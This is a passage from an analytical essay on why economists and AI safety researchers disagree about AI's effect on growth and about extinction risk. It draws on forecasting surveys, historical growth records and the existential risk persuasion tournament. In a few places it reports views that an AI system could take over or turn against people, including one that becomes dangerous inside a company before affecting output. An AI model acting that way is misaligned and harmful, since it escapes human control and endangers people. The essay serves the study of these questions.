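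Economists are just as divided. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, a quarter of economists put the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. If progress is rapid, a quarter of the economists expected annual growth of at least 4.5% up to 2030, well above the median AI expert's 3.7%. Any explanation of the gap between the two professions therefore has to allow for a lot of overlap.

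### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

In October 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham, who had compiled a long list of growth forecasts, argued that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and much less over its current effects, how quickly firms will adopt it, or how easily its services can replace human ones.

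Acemoglu's tiny productivity gain and the explosive growth in Trammell and Korinek's survey of models come from broadly compatible economic reasoning, but Acemoglu considered AI much like today's, while in the models, machines do research and production. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes the range of estimates largely to AI researchers expecting AGI and most economists not expecting it.

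Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim on their survey and came to the opposite conclusion. They illustrate their method with two imaginary forecasters:

| | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

A and B disagree mostly about how likely rapid AI progress is. If B accepted A's 40% chance of rapid progress and changed nothing else, B's forecast would rise to 3.8%, closing most of the gap with A's. If B instead accepted A's growth figures but kept the 10% chance, B's forecast would fall to 2.6%.

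Karger and colleagues generalise this comparison by calculating how much of the total variance in growth forecasts comes from disagreement between forecasters and how much from each forecaster's own uncertainty. The total variance is what would result from repeatedly picking a forecaster at random, then one of the two scenarios according to that forecaster's probabilities, and then a growth rate from the range the forecaster considers plausible.

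| Source of variance in growth forecasts | Two-forecaster example | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 3% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 14.3% |
| Forecasters' own uncertainty | 86% | 83.6% | 80.3% | 85.2% |

Economists' 2030 growth forecasts typically differed from the average by about 0.6 percentage points because of their views about the effects of AI, and by less than 0.1 points because of their views about the chance of rapid progress. Those who thought rapid progress relatively likely forecast only slightly higher growth than the others.

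The 0.3% is small partly because the economists expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. Someone who raised the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 40% would therefore raise their growth forecast by 0.3 percentage points. If the sample had included many people who expect 15 or 30% growth from very capable AI, disagreement about when or whether it arrives would have mattered far more. The survey shows what economists disagree about among themselves, which may differ from what they disagree about with the AI Futures Project.

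A more serious weakness is that people may have imagined different AI when reading the same description. One economist might picture systems that barely meet the description of rapid progress, and another systems far beyond it. If the second forecasts faster growth, the method counts this as a disagreement about economics even though it is about AI. Karger and colleagues accept the problem but think it is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

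The method also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of those two is more likely as economic disagreement. Even so, the survey does not support Cunningham's claim, because disagreement about growth within the rapid scenario alone accounts for 5.6% of the variance, many times the 0.3%.

The two findings can each be true of different people. Cunningham's explanation accounts for published estimates, which often make very different assumptions about what AI can do. It does not explain well why economists such as Moll and Imas, who accept that AI may soon be extremely capable, still expect modest growth.

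### Two histories of growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for well over a century, through electrification, the car and the computer. Economists in the survey often cited this kind of record. It has been an excellent guide to future growth, and economists who spent the 2010s explaining why growth was so slow had a recent reason to trust it over technologists' promises.

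People who expect explosive growth usually use data going back thousands of years, as Davidson did. Over that period growth has sped up enormously, and steady growth looks like a recent phase. Extrapolating from the previous century would have been about right for most of history but would have missed the Industrial Revolution, the change that mattered most.

Both records are limited as evidence about transformative AI. The modern record comes from a time when people still did most of the work, and the ancient record is a poor guide to dates, as Hanson's forecasts showed.

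Economists and safety researchers probably disagree about growth partly because they rely on different historical records, but people who know both records still disagree, as Davidson and Benjamin Jones did. Neither record offers much evidence about extinction by AI, since neither contains anything like it.

### Growth and catastrophe are different forecasts

An AI catastrophe could come before any economic boom. An AI system that automated research inside one company would add little to GDP until the company sold the results, and it could become dangerous before then. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until AI has some effect in the physical world from the time until people can no longer change the outcome. That point could come before AI has large physical effects.

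Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that AI could kill everyone, expects roughly ordinary growth until a sudden disaster. If he is right, economists' GDP forecasts could be accurate every year until the disaster. In 2018, Christiano instead expected world output to double within four years before it ever doubled within one. Four years of growth at about 19% a year would be a clear warning. He now thinks AI could take over within the next year. If it did, there would have been no such warning, because growth is still ordinary.

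Economists tend to think about existential risk in terms of its effect on output. Some of those surveyed listed it as one more factor that could hold back GDP if AI progressed rapidly.

The wording of a question affects forecasts even among people who build AI. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Slow adoption could explain some of this 69-year gap but is unlikely to explain most of it, so the researchers were probably also responding to how the questions were put.

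Much of the apparent disagreement between economists and safety researchers arises because they were forecasting different things. But people still disagree when they answer the same question about extinction, as they did in the tournament described below.

### Professional habits and motives

Economists build careers on showing that one thing caused another, usually with data from the past. For example, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline, but it was not strongly linked to whether the workers' own firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Testing for causes in this way protects economists from false alarms, but it cannot be done for machines that do not exist yet. Researchers who speculate about such machines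 therefore have little to offer a journal that wants a demonstrated causal effect.

Safety research has a different problem, which is that people who find its arguments unconvincing seldom join the field. Suppose 1,000 people study the case for extinction by AI. Fifty conclude that the risk is 20%, and the other 950 conclude that it is 1%. If only the fifty become safety researchers, the field's average estimate is 20%, while the average across all 1,000 is about 2%.

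Because of selection, the fifty's agreement with one another is weak evidence that they are right, though they may have understood something the others missed. Selection has the opposite effect on academic economics, which looks more sceptical than it otherwise would because people like Korinek and Imas have left for AI companies.

Critics also accuse both sides of motivated reasoning. Safety researchers' jobs and grants depend on other people sharing their fears, and AI companies can attract investors by exaggerating what their products will do. Economists have spent decades working on models in which people remain necessary, and, like most highly trained professionals, they may not want to believe a machine could soon do their work.

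Such motives are plausible, but they often give people reasons to argue either way. Moll and Imas worry that inflated expectations of growth will mislead people, yet Imas works for a company that could profit from those expectations. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause that would cost AI companies a great deal, which suggests they are not acting for the industry, though alarming forecasts bring their own group attention. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Independence would help readers trust a forecast, though independent forecasters can still be wrong.

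### Estimates that lag the technology

Economic research is slow. Acemoglu's estimate, published in 2025, relied on ratings from 2023. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the low growth estimates cover only models such as GPT-4. Karger and colleagues finished collecting forecasts in February 2026, nine months before the METR report. They acknowledge that studies of the labour market have lagged behind AI's spread.

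The AI Futures Project, by contrast, revised its forecasts within weeks of new evidence, but they were not consistently accurate. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that their scenario had been too optimistic about measurable progress in 2025, which ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%. By November, they calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario, which had been far too cautious on that measure.

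The lag explains why some published numbers are too low, since economists who wrote in 2023 had little reason to consider systems that could work alone for a day. It cannot explain why economists who know the current systems are still sceptical. Moll and Imas published in September 2026 and Coyle in December, and their objections about investment, demand and what people value do not depend on having used older AI systems.

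### Could argument narrow the gap?

If the two sides disagreed only because neither had heard the other's best arguments, a long debate should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022. About half were superforecasters. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the rest were mostly people who studied existential risks at universities, research labs or think tanks, so this second group had the selection problem described above.

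Participants first made forecasts alone before discussing them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged the groups, let them debate again and asked for new forecasts. They rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

The gap between experts and superforecasters barely narrowed. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

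A smaller follow-up on AI, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about its risks. The "concerned" participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds. Neither side changed its views much after reading the other's material and talking at length, according to Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024).

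The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information could not explain the disagreement. That left differences over the long-term future and over who has the burden of proof. People who think predictions of an unprecedented disaster need strong evidence will start with a risk estimate near zero, while those who think the developers of superhuman machines should have to show that the machines are safe will start much higher. The same facts may not change either estimate very much.

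Timing also explained part of the gap. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. A sceptic who expects dangerous AI in 2300 and a safety researcher who expects it in 2027 may agree on more than their risk estimates for 2100 suggest.

Few of the sceptics took part as economists, so these studies are only indirect evidence about the profession. But they make it less likely that a good literature review would lead economists and safety researchers to agree.

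The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. Those 38 covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy as well as AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38.

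Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later happened, and experts had given 24.6%. The experts did better on this measure, but it counts only advances that occurred, so anyone who expected AI to succeed at everything would also score well. The advances are also closely related, since one unexpectedly good generation of models can produce several of them at once.

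These results are a reason to discount sceptical forecasts of how fast AI will improve. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because a system can pass a mathematics benchmark years earlier than forecast without being any more likely to turn against people. The questions in the follow-up should be more informative, since both sides picked them in advance as the ones most likely to change their minds. The last answers are due by 2030.
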